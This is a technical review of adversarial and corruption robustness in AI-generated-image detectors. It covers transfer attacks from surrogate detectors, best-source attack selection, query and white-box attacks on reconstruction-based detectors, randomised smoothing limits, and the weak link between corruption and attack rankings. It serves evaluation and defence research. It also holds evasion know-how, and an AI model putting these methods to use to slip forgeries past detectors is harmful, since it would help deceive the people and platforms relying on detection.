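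| DINOv2-Reg | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| ViT-T | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| CoDE | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

All nine detectors lost accuracy. DDA had the best score on clean images but fell close to chance at the smallest perturbation budget, while the two DINOv2 detectors kept an AUROC above 0.7 at 16/255. Eddoubi and colleagues do not establish why DDA and OmniAID fell so far. A plausible reason is that each resembles one of the seven source detectors, since design strongly affected how well attacks transferred among those seven. The team also tested a small sample on two commercial services.

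The attack behind these scores perturbs both real and fake images, pushing each towards the wrong label. A forger normally controls only the fakes, so the scores show more damage to the ranking than one forger would cause. The larger perturbation budgets also change the images substantially. Average structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, was 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255.

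A control experiment helps separate the effect of the attack's search from the effect of simply disturbing the pixels. Random noise held to the same budgets cut the seven original detectors' AUROC by an average of 9.8% to 15.9%, depending on the budget. The attack, computed each time without the detector under test, cut it by 64.8% to 86.8%. (The paper calls this relative drop in AUROC an "attack success rate", but it is not a share of images.) Most of the damage to these seven detectors therefore came from the search. The evidence for this is weaker for DINOv2, DINOv2-Reg and ViT-T, because the control did not include them and their AUROC fell by between 9% and 22%, not far from what noise alone did to the other detectors.

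### Why failing RAID means more than passing it

A large drop in a detector's performance on RAID at 8/255 is good evidence that the detector is weak. An attacker with full access to the detector could reuse the RAID images, so a white-box attack with the same perturbation budget could reduce performance at least as much.

A detector that does well on RAID has withstood only a fixed set of images computed in advance. It may do well because its weaknesses differ from those of the seven source detectors, as the Corvi detector's differed from UnivFD's, or because it resizes or crops its input in a way that happens to disrupt these perturbations. An attacker who knew about the resizing or cropping could allow for it. Eddoubi and colleagues describe RAID as a necessary but not sufficient test.

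### Sixty detectors and the choice of source

RAID shows that transfer depends on how similar two detectors are, but its seven detectors differ in many ways at once. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, varied the differences systematically. They trained 60 face-manipulation detectors, one for every combination of three choices:

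- **Backbone**, the network's architecture: three convolutional networks and three transformers, which compare patches across the whole image.
- **Pretraining**, the task the network learned first: recognising everyday objects or recognising faces.
- **Training data**: face swaps, transferred expressions, wholly generated faces, edited faces, or all four.

They then perturbed each of 2,000 fakes against every detector with two attacks, both at a budget of 8/255, which produced 240,000 images. Success rates here are shares of images, as defined earlier, whereas RAID reports drops in AUROC. They attacked only fakes, which matches a forger's position better than RAID does.

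The first attack, AutoAttack, combines several methods, including a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and a random search that needs only the detector's scores. The second, CW-EOT, averages its loss over copies of the image with slight rotation, shifting, rescaling and noise. It also aims to push the score past the source detector's threshold by a margin. Both features may help its perturbations work on a detector that processes images slightly differently.

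Against the detector used to compute the attacks, the average success rates were 99.78% for AutoAttack and 99.96% for CW-EOT. Against the other 59 detectors, they were 7.21% and 19.52%. Those two lower averages alone are not enough to conclude that a private detector is fairly safe.

The averages combine very different pairs. Mamede and colleagues measured what makes a pair compatible by comparing pairs that shared a property with pairs that did not, holding the other relevant properties fixed. The table gives the increase in success rate, in percentage points.

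| Property shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Architecture family only | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight increases are statistically significant, but their order depends on the attack. Matching the target's backbone helps most with AutoAttack, while matching its pretraining or training data helps more with CW-EOT. The effect of pretraining matters in practice because many developers start from the same few public models. Even if a company keeps its detector and training images secret, the detector could share weaknesses with every other detector built from the same public model.

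### What an average over sources hides

A detector can have a serious weakness even when attacks on it have a low average success rate. Suppose a target detector catches five fakes, and an attacker perturbs each one against four surrogates, A to D. A tick marks a perturbed fake that the target accepts as real.

| Source | Fake 1 | Fake 2 | Fake 3 | Fake 4 | Fake 5 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
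| A | ✓ | | | | | 20% |
| B | | | | | | 0% |
| C | | ✓ | ✓ | | | 40% |
| D | | | | ✓ | | 20% |
| Best source for each fake | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 80% |

The attack's average success rate over the four sources is 20%, and the best single source reaches 40%. But four of the five fakes have at least one version that gets through, so an attacker who can pick the right version of each fake succeeds 80% of the time. If the tester excludes C because it shares the target's backbone, the average falls to 13% and the 80% falls to 40%.

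Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends choosing the strongest attack for each image before averaging the error over all images. Papers often instead report the error rate under each attack and treat the highest as the worst case. He shows that this can understate the worst-case error by almost 100 percentage points when there are many attacks and each fools the model on a different image.

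Mamede and colleagues calculated the best-source figure in two ways. The looser version allows any detector except the target as a source. The stricter version also excludes any detector that has the target's backbone or whose training data includes every kind of fake the target trained on.

| How the source is chosen | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all other detectors | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
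| Best for each image, close relatives excluded | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| Best for each image, any other detector | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

Even without closely related models, nearly two-thirds of the fakes had at least one version that fooled the average target. The same perturbed images produced both the 7.21% and the 64.48%, without a larger budget or a new attack.

The best-source figure has its own bias, towards pessimism. After the exclusions, there are still 30 or 40 sources and two attacks for each target, or 60 or 80 versions of every fake. Choosing the right version requires feedback from the target, so a forger with a single attempt would do worse. A forger who could submit all the versions and see the verdicts would match the figure, with far fewer queries than the thousands that verdict-only attacks typically need. The 64.48% figure is therefore a better estimate for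 private detectors that forgers can query than for those they can't.

The exclusions also still allow sources with the same pretraining as the target, the property that mattered most for CW-EOT. Some fakes probably scored so close to the target's threshold that almost any disturbance would have moved a few of their many versions across it, and the study reports no control with 60 or 80 samples of random noise. The detectors were also not strong to begin with. Their mean AUROC was 93.1% on the one kind of fake that most of them had trained on, but 75.3% across all kinds. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. These limitations do not make the source average a good measure of robustness, but the size of the gap may differ for better detectors.

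### What a failed attack leaves open

Robustness measured by attacks is always an optimistic estimate, because a stronger attack may succeed where a weaker one failed. The size of the error is hard to predict, but several results give an idea of it.

Poor attack settings alone can make a detector look stronger. At a budget of 8/255, the RAID attack reduced AUROC by 64.8% with a step size of 0.01 (about 2.6 brightness levels), but by 40.1% with a step size of 0.05, which is larger than the whole budget. Results also depend on the attack method. At the same budget, PGD cut the AUROC of one convolutional detector by 53.8%, whereas CWA, an attack designed for transfer, cut it by 93.7%. The results for the nine unseen detectors all come from PGD, so they probably understate the damage CWA would do at that budget. At 32/255, however, CWA did less damage to UnivFD than PGD did, which is a reason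 to run several attacks and keep the most damaging result for each image.

Some tests aim the attack at the wrong target. AEROBLADE, for example, has no trained classifier. It passes an image through the part of a generator that compresses pictures into a compact code and expands them again, and it labels the image fake if the copy comes back nearly unchanged. One earlier test attacked it with perturbations computed on a surrogate, a convolutional network. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, instead searched for perturbations that make the copy worse. At budgets of only 3/255 or 4/255, AEROBLADE and two similar detectors generally did no better than guessing. The test was small, with 300 fake and 100 real images, but the drop was large. A forger who uses an open generator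 already has the component that such a detector relies on, which amounts to white-box access.

Other detectors appear safe partly because their gradients are hard to compute. DIRE's reconstruction takes many diffusion steps, and ordinary backpropagation through them needs an impractical amount of memory. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used a technique that avoids storing every step. At 8/255, the accuracy of DIRE, AEROBLADE and a third reconstruction-based detector dropped to nearly 0%. When the attack was computed on a detector that used a different method from the target, and was usually trained on a different generator's images, the target's average accuracy was between 49% and 52% on a test set that was half real and half fake. AEROBLADE's was 50.00%, the score a detector gets if it puts every image in the same class.

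PGD can also miss damaging changes because the detector's gradients don't point toward them. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider tests with standard attacks and default settings very limited in value. They ask testers to study how a defence works and design an attack against it, as Demchenko and colleagues did for reconstruction.

Testers can check whether their attack is strong enough for its failure to be meaningful. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying the defended model so that it is certain to have adversarial examples, then running the same attack on it. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the original model is little evidence of robustness. The white-box runs by Mamede and colleagues provided a similar check for their transfer study. Both attacks almost always fooled the detectors they were computed on, so broken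 attacks cannot explain the low transfer averages.

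## Why can a detector withstand heavy noise and still fail under a tiny chosen change?

In the control experiment by Eddoubi and colleagues, random noise did far less damage than chosen perturbations held to the same pixel limits. This is mostly because an image contains so many pixel values that even strong random noise moves it very little in any one direction, whereas an attack can put its whole change into the direction that most affects the detector's output.

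### From an error rate in noise to a distance

An image can be represented as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, d is 150,528. Each image is a point in a space of d dimensions, and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. The detector's decision boundary is the surface in this space where its output switches between "fake" and "real".

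Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each of the image's d values. Each squared change averages σ², so the length of the noise is close to σ√d. With σ = 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, this is 0.1 × 388 = 38.8. Nearly every sample has almost exactly this length because there are so many dimensions.

Suppose the boundary near the image is flat and lies at distance r. Any noise then consists of a part pointing straight at the boundary and a part running parallel to it, and only the first part can change the verdict. In any single direction, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of just σ, however many other dimensions there are. The noisy image therefore crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. If μ is this error rate, solving for r gives the formula that Ford, Gilmer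 and colleagues use in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*:

**Distance to the nearest error = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)**

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If a detector misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33 and the nearest misclassified image is 0.23 from the original. A typical noisy copy is 38.8 from the original, about 167 times as far.

This ratio equals √d divided by the absolute value of Φ⁻¹(μ), so it grows with the number of pixels and doesn't depend on the noise level. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already shown that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to √d.

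The distance increases very slowly as the detector becomes more accurate in noise. The table shows the formula's results at σ = 0.1, and how much each value changes when the total change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Change per value, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.20 |
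| One in a million | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 | 0.39 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the image's distance from the boundary, and crossing it still takes a change of less than a third of a brightness step per value. Image files store only whole steps, but this hardly restricts an attacker. If the verdict depends about equally on every value, changing each by one step in the right direction moves the image 1.52 towards the boundary, more than three times the distance needed even at one error in a million.

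Most of these rows would look the same in an ordinary noise test. If a detector makes no mistakes on 1,000 noisy copies of an image, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such copies is below about 0.3%. If the decision boundary is flat, this guarantees only that the boundary is at least about 0.27 away from the image.

### How well the flat picture fits real networks

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks that classify photographs of objects. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances to these errors were close to the formula's prediction. A network trained on adversarial perturbations deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

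The fit is looser for individual images. For one small photograph, the formula predicted an error at 0.081, and PGD found one at 0.159. For a picture of a panda, the formula predicted an error at 0.246, based on how often noise made the network label the panda a miniature poodle. An attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189, but an attack that allowed any wrong label needed only 0.024. The formula therefore gives a reasonable idea of the distance's scale, but it cannot certify that an image is safe. None of the networks was a deepfake detector, so the fit for detectors could be better or worse.

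A detector can misclassify some noisy copies of an image even when no error lies close to the clean image. If the boundary curved all the way round the image at a distance of about 39, about 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 would fall outside it, but no error would be nearer than that. The formula works for real networks because their boundaries are not usually shaped like this.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result that assumes nothing about the boundary's shape. If the error rate in noise is μ, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This holds for the curved boundary too, because nearly all the noisy copies lie just inside it. In the five models that Ford and colleagues checked, the measured distances were already close to this theoretical maximum. The inequality applies to noisy images, though, and a forger usually starts from a clean one.

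They also found a clear exception in a network trained on adversarial perturbations of handwritten digits. It resisted small changes but did worse in noise than an ordinary network, with 78.2% accuracy at σ = 0.3 compared with 96.9%. It had apparently learned to turn each grey value into black or white, which removes small changes but makes its decision boundary far from flat.

Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are two signs of the same problem, and that the researchers studying them should work together more closely. They recommended that papers on adversarial defences also report accuracy on corrupted images. Several defences that stronger attacks had defeated also hadn't improved accuracy on noisy images, so a noise test could have revealed their weakness earlier.

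In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and found a successful perturbation for 94.2% of images. They then tested each of these images with 2,000 random perturbations drawn from a ball with a radius ten times the length of the successful attack. At least one of the 2,000 changed the classifier's answer for only 2.5% of these images. They conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to find adversarial weaknesses, because the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

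The two papers are compatible because noise ten times as long as the attack is still weak in any single direction. If the decision boundary is flat, the noise must be about 167 times as long as the attack to cause errors 1% of the time, so the ResNet50 test should have produced practically no failures. The 2.5% failure rate suggests that some boundaries curve towards the image or that the attack did not always find the nearest error. Noise errors are therefore good evidence that adversarial errors are nearby, but finding none in a test is weak evidence that an image is safe. The geometry does not determine whether noise scores and attack scores rise together across real deepfake detectors, so that has to be measured.

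The link also suggests that if a network makes fewer errors in noise, an adversary should need a larger change to fool it. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested this with 66 million synthetic drawings of curves, which a network had to sort by whether the curve crossed itself. A white-box attack of length 0.15 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. When they trained the network with noise of σ = 0.08, its accuracy under the same attack was 92.84%. At twice the resolution, with the attack scaled to keep the same change per pixel, its accuracy was 88.52%.

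That is a large improvement, but the attack was small. If the decision boundary is flat, a 3% error rate under the training noise is enough to keep the nearest error at a distance of 0.15. A budget of 8/255 per pixel on the smaller drawings would have allowed a perturbation of length 1.88, more than twelve times that distance.

### Randomised smoothing: turning noise into a guarantee

The same geometry can also produce a proof of robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace a classifier's single answer with a vote. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would receive the verdict "fake", then with two classes the vote stays "fake" for every change shorter than

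**R = σΦ⁻¹(p)**

Suppose an attacker moves the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the classifier may now call some of them real. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all classifiers that call a share p of the original cloud fake, the share falls most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), which is still a majority as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier keeps at least this share, so the guarantee holds whatever the shape of the boundary.

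With μ = 1 − p, this is the same expression as before. The earlier formula estimates the distance to an ordinary detector's nearest error, assuming the boundary is flat. The smoothing formula doesn't need that assumption, and it gives a distance within which the vote cannot change.

The guaranteed distance R is short, only 0.58 when σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99. A change of up to 8/255 to every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour image can have a length of 12.2, about 21 times as much. Guaranteeing that length at the same p would require noise with σ = 5.2, more than five times the full range from black to white, and no classifier could read an image under so much noise.

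The guarantee is conservative, so a smoothed detector might withstand changes somewhat larger than R. But when Cohen and colleagues attacked their smoothed classifier on images it had certified, they found errors within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%.

In their results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, certified accuracy fell quickly with distance. The best smoothed classifier was correct and certified out to a distance of 0.5 on 49% of images, and out to 3.0 on only 12%. Certifying each image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds of computing. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the certified distance is only about 4σ, because the sample cannot rule out that a very small share of noisy copies would get a different label. Taking a vote without certifying it took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier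 abstains when the vote is too close, and an attacker may be able to make it abstain.

Changing the type of noise does not solve the problem. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved a limit for noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every value in the image. For a fixed noise level and fixed vote shares, the largest change per value that randomized smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of values. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. In the example above, a guaranteed length of 0.58 corresponds to a limit of 0.38 brightness steps on every value.

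Cohen and colleagues argue that σ can increase with resolution, because the content that distinguishes the classes remains visible under stronger noise in larger images. This is convincing for classes such as cats and aeroplanes, but it may not hold for detectors that rely on patterns a few pixels wide, because those patterns don't necessarily grow with the image. The p = 0.99 in the example may also be optimistic, since the detector in *Detecting Deepfakes via Hamiltonian Dynamics* fell to an AUROC of 0.857 at σ = 0.1.

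Smoothing nevertheless scales to large networks, unlike most other certification methods, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes it as the state of the art.

### Compression, blur and resizing are different

Both formulas rely on Gaussian noise having the same strength in every direction and being independent of the image. The ordinary operations applied to images online do not have these properties. JPEG compression removes different information from different images. Blur always moves an image towards a smoother version of itself. Resizing changes the number of pixels, so the original and the result are not points in the same space.

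These operations also produce one result for a given setting, rather than many random copies, so there is no error rate to put into the formula. If a 224 by 224 image changes as much as Telegram changed the images in Dell'Anna and colleagues' test, an average of 37.1 decibels, the result is about 5.4 away from the original. If the detector fails on that result, an error exists at that distance, but the nearest error to the original could be much closer. If the detector gets it right, we learn almost nothing about the other images around it.

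Even mild compression can undo robustness to noise. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy photographs and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. The network was 57% accurate when they added the noise directly, but only 10% accurate on the benchmark's published noisy images, which had been saved as JPEGs. The two versions look nearly the same to a person.

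The smoothing guarantee has a similar restriction. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes it as a guarantee against additive perturbations. Researchers have extended smoothing to some geometric transformations, but each extension covers only the transformations it models. A certificate against small pixel changes doesn't cover cropping or recompressing a fake, because either operation can change the image by much more than R.

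### What happens as fakes come to resemble real images

A detector's boundary has to separate real images from fakes, and there is less room for it as the two become more alike. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, prove a limit on how well a detector can perform if it must also be stable under noise.

They add the noise to the detector's internal features, the numbers that its first layers compute from an image, and not to the pixels. A detector is (σ, α)-robust if noise of size σ in these features leaves its verdict unchanged with probability at least 1 − α, for both real and fake images. The difference between the two classes is their Wasserstein distance W. To find it, pair the real images with the fakes so that the average distance between partners, measured in the features, is as small as possible; that average is W. For Gaussian noise, the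 theorem states:

**AUROC ≤ (ψ − ψ²/2) / (1 − α) + (1 + 2α − 2α²) / (2(1 − α)), with ψ = erf(W / (2√2σ))**

The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as W grows relative to σ. The proof has three steps:

1. Noise turns each image into a cloud of possible feature values. If a real image and a fake are close together, their clouds overlap, and ψ is an upper limit on how distinguishable the two noisy classes are.
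2. No detector can separate the noisy classes better than this overlap allows, so its AUROC on them is at most ½ + ψ − ψ²/2.
3. A robust detector gives nearly the same verdicts with and without noise, so its AUROC on clean images can't be much higher.

With α at 1%, the formula gives these limits:

| Distance between real and fake images (W) | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|
| 4σ | No limit below 1 |
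| 2σ | 0.97 |
| 1σ | 0.83 |
| 0.5σ | 0.69 |
| 0.1σ | 0.55 |

The theorem does not limit a detector's AUROC while the classes are more than about 2.6σ apart. Below that distance, tolerating more noise lowers the maximum AUROC a detector can reach. If generators improve until the distance W between the classes is close to zero, every detector that stays stable at a fixed σ can do little better than guess.

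How much this restricts real detectors depends on the assumptions. W is a distance between the classes in one detector's features, so a new generator's output can look more realistic to people without reducing W, and a detector with different features may keep the classes farther apart. Saberi and colleagues also found that small pixel changes can cause large changes in the features, so a given noise level σ does not correspond to a fixed JPEG quality or perturbation budget. Their proof applies the stability condition at every possible threshold, but a detector in use needs stable verdicts only at the threshold it uses.

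The theorem concerns random noise in the features rather than a search for the worst change, but it still limits some detectors built to resist attacks. If a detector's verdict stays the same under every feature change up to a certain size, it will also nearly always stay the same under random noise that rarely exceeds that size, so the theorem's upper bound applies to that detector too.

To test the trade-off, Saberi and colleagues trained face-swap detectors on frames from FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated videos. They froze the early layers of two networks and trained the rest with increasing amounts of noise in the features. For each detector, they measured the noise level at which 1% of verdicts changed. AUROC fell as this noise level rose, for both networks and both kinds of face swap. The direction agrees with the theorem, but the experiment did not measure W, so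 the decline could come from the difficulty of training on noisy features rather than from the limit.

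## Does a good corruption score predict a good adversarial score?

Researchers have to put the same detectors through both tests to find out whether those that handle ordinary processing best also handle attacks best. The studies that have done so clearly show that a high corruption score does not guarantee a high adversarial score, since a detector can score close to 90% on heavily degraded images and close to zero under attack. They provide much weaker evidence about whether detectors rank the same way on both tests, mainly because they compare so few detectors.

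### Four detectors, two degradations, five attacks

Mavali and colleagues tested four detectors in a study posted in 2024 and since revised. UnivFD and DRCT-CLIP use CLIP features, while Corvi and DRCT-ConvB are convolutional networks. All four were trained on the same real photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, so differences in training data cannot explain differences in their scores.

The test set has 1,500 images, half real and half fake, with 500 from each of three datasets. Synthbuster supplied fakes from the generator the detectors had trained on. Chameleon's fakes had passed as real with human viewers, and the third dataset's came from GPT-4o. The team degraded these images at two levels:

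- **Medium**: shrinking to 75% of the original size and JPEG compression at quality 50, to imitate a typical social network.
- **Heavy**: blur with σ = 1, shrinking to half size, JPEG compression at quality 20, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

They also ran five attacks, each with a budget of 8/255. Four are transfer attacks. The simplest runs PGD on one surrogate, and the ensemble attack runs it on all the detectors except the target. The Diverse Input attack is the ensemble attack with random changes, such as resizing, applied to the image at every step. The universal attack uses a single pattern optimized to work on most images. The fifth is a query attack, which estimates the target's gradient from its outputs on slightly altered copies of the image. As in RAID, all five attacks perturb both real and fake images, each towards the wrong label.

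The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the three datasets, from the study's main results.

| Detector | Clean | Medium degradation | Heavy degradation | Query attack | Diverse Input attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 91.4 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 66.2 | 0.1 |
| DRCT-CLIP | 87.7 | 73.2 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 0.0 |
| Corvi | 85.4 | 77.4 | 55.9 | 86.4 | 0.0 |
| DRCT-ConvB | 85.6 | 80.4 | 46.8 | 71.3 | 0.0 |

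UnivFD lost less than two points under heavy degradation but 25 under the query attack, more than any other detector. Corvi lost almost 30 points under heavy degradation and none under the query attack. On these figures, a platform that picked the detector with the best corruption score would have picked the one that did worst under the query attack.

Corvi's score is a point higher under attack than on clean images, which suggests that the attack was weak. The attack used 50 samples for each gradient estimate and stopped after 500 queries, so it could make only about ten estimates. Mavali and colleagues attribute its poor results to the small number of queries and the way it sampled.

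### What a rank correlation of −0.8 is worth

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. With n detectors, and d the difference between a detector's two ranks, the formula is:

**ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))**

| Detector | Rank after heavy degradation | Rank under query attack | d² |
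|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| DRCT-CLIP | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Corvi | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| DRCT-ConvB | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. With only four detectors, this is weak evidence that those which tolerate corruption are worse at resisting attacks. Four detectors can finish in 24 different orders. If the two tests were unrelated, every order would be equally likely, and eight of the 24 give a correlation with an absolute value of at least 0.8. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 8/24, or about 0.33.

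Four detectors are too few for any rank correlation to reach the conventional 0.05 significance level. Only two of the 24 possible orders give a perfect correlation (1 or −1), so even that has a p-value of 0.083. With ten detectors, a correlation of about 0.65 in either direction would reach that level. The four detectors are also not fully independent, since two share CLIP and two share the DRCT training method.

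The correlation is sensitive to small differences in score. DRCT-ConvB beats DRCT-CLIP under the query attack by only 0.2 points, and swapping their ranks would change the correlation from −0.8 to −0.4.

A more serious problem is that the study's main results do not all match its appendix, which breaks them down by dataset. Averaging the appendix's three figures for each detector should reproduce the main results. It does so for UnivFD and almost exactly for DRCT-CLIP, but for the query attack it gives 64.5 instead of 86.4 for Corvi and 58.0 instead of 71.3 for DRCT-ConvB. The overall average of 64.9 quoted in the study's text matches the appendix. With the appendix figures, the two CLIP-based detectors lead in both tests and the correlation becomes +0.8.

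The two sets of figures agree for the simplest transfer attack, PGD computed on one surrogate, so this attack can serve as a check. The next table compares several equally reasonable ways to calculate the correlation from the published scores.

| Corruption score | Attack score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy degradation | Query attack, main results | −0.8 |
| Heavy degradation | Query attack, appendix | +0.8 |
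| Heavy degradation | PGD, averaged over surrogates | +0.4 |
| Medium degradation | Query attack, either version | −0.4 |
| Medium degradation | PGD, averaged over surrogates | 0.0 |

The choice of images matters as much as the choice of attack. Under the query attack in the appendix, Corvi scores highest of the four detectors on Synthbuster (98.5) and lowest on Chameleon (24.6). The study is good evidence that these detectors are vulnerable, but it cannot establish whether their corruption and attack rankings agree, disagree or are unrelated.

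### Agreement in ranking and agreement in level

A corruption score could predict an adversarial score in two senses. The detector that does best on one test might also do best on the other, which would help someone choosing between detectors. Or a detector that scores high on one test might also score high on the other, which someone needs to know before relying on a detector. In one example from ImageDetectBench, a benchmark by Guo and colleagues, the same detector does best on both tests but scores high on only one.

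It includes three open passive detectors. UnivCLIP follows the design of UnivFD but uses a smaller version of CLIP. FreqDetect applies a simple classifier to an image's frequency spectrum. DE-FAKE combines CLIP features of an image and its caption, on the theory that a generated image matches its caption more closely than a photograph does. If an image has no caption, another model generates one.

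All three trained on images corrupted by JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. The corruption test used these five corruptions and three new ones: HEIF compression, Rayleigh noise and an elastic distortion. The adversarial test used the score-based and decision-based query attacks described earlier and a white-box PGD attack.

DE-FAKE performed best of the three detectors under corruption and was also the hardest to fool with query attacks. On a set of real photographs and Stable Diffusion images, its accuracy was 88% after JPEG compression at quality 40. After a blur with a radius of one pixel, its accuracy was 81%, compared with 66% for UnivCLIP.

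But under the score-based attack, which allowed up to 10,000 queries per image, DE-FAKE missed more than a fifth of the fakes. The decision-based attack fooled it with changes that were hard to see. In the white-box test, it misclassified every image, real and fake, at a perturbation budget of 0.003. That is about three-quarters of the smallest brightness change an ordinary image file can store, and about a tenth of the budget that Mavali and colleagues used.

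Agreement on the best detector is weak evidence that corruption scores predict adversarial scores, because two unrelated tests of three detectors would rank the same one first a third of the time. Accuracy on clean images can also produce this agreement, since a detector that starts higher tends to stay higher after moderate corruption or perturbation. That may explain why DE-FAKE beat FreqDetect, which classified only 80% of the clean images correctly, but not why it beat UnivCLIP, which started at the same 94% as DE-FAKE.

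### When every detector scores zero

The Diverse Input attack reduced all four detectors to an AUROC of 0.1% or less, a floor effect that leaves no meaningful ranking for a corruption score to predict. UnivFD came first both under this attack and under heavy degradation, but its 0.1-point lead under the attack is too small to show that corruption scores predict adversarial ones.

White-box tests at the usual budgets nearly always have this problem, as those by Eddoubi and colleagues do. A somewhat smaller budget may not separate the detectors either. Most of the attacks run by Mavali and colleagues were nearly as effective at 4/255 as at 8/255.

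Scores on corruption tests also have a floor, at the 50% expected from guessing. In the *REALIS* tests by Gushchin and colleagues, processing reduced the average AUROC from 0.93 to 0.69 on the easiest generator's images and from 0.62 to 0.53 on the hardest generator's images. This halved the gap between the two generators, even though the hardest generator's images also became harder to detect. After heavy degradation, Corvi and DRCT-ConvB were both close to 50%, so their order in that test is not very informative either.

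Detectors that an attack fools every time can still be compared by how large a change the attack needs. Guo and colleagues did this for the decision-based attack, which always succeeds by design. They measured how different the final image looked from the original using LPIPS, a score that compares images through a neural network's features.

### Do semantic features resist attack?

One proposed link between the two kinds of robustness is the type of evidence a detector uses. Mavali and colleagues suggest that CLIP-based detectors tolerate degradation better than convolutional detectors because they rely on high-level features of the picture and depend less on fine detail. In *Nearly Solved?*, Levy and Liebmann (2024) extend this idea to attacks, arguing that an attacker can easily disturb evidence contained in a few pixels, but not evidence in what the picture shows, such as a well-known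 person in a very unlikely setting.

LaDeDa and a CLIP-based detector were both trained on frames from manipulated videos. LaDeDa scores each patch of 9 by 9 pixels separately and averages the results, so it can only use local evidence. The CLIP-based detector keeps CLIP fixed and learns a short prompt that helps CLIP match images with the words "real" and "fake". A query attack with a perturbation budget of 10/255 and about 1,000 queries fooled LaDeDa on 70% of the fakes it had caught, and fooled the CLIP-based detector on 30% of the fakes that it had caught.

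That difference is large, but it comes from a university course project with several weaknesses. Neither detector worked well before the attack. LaDeDa had an AUROC of 79.6%, and the CLIP-based detector had only 63.8%, which fell to 55.8% under attack. The detectors also differ in much more than the type of evidence they use, including their architecture and how much of the network was trained. A detector can also resist a query attack merely because its gradient is hard to estimate.

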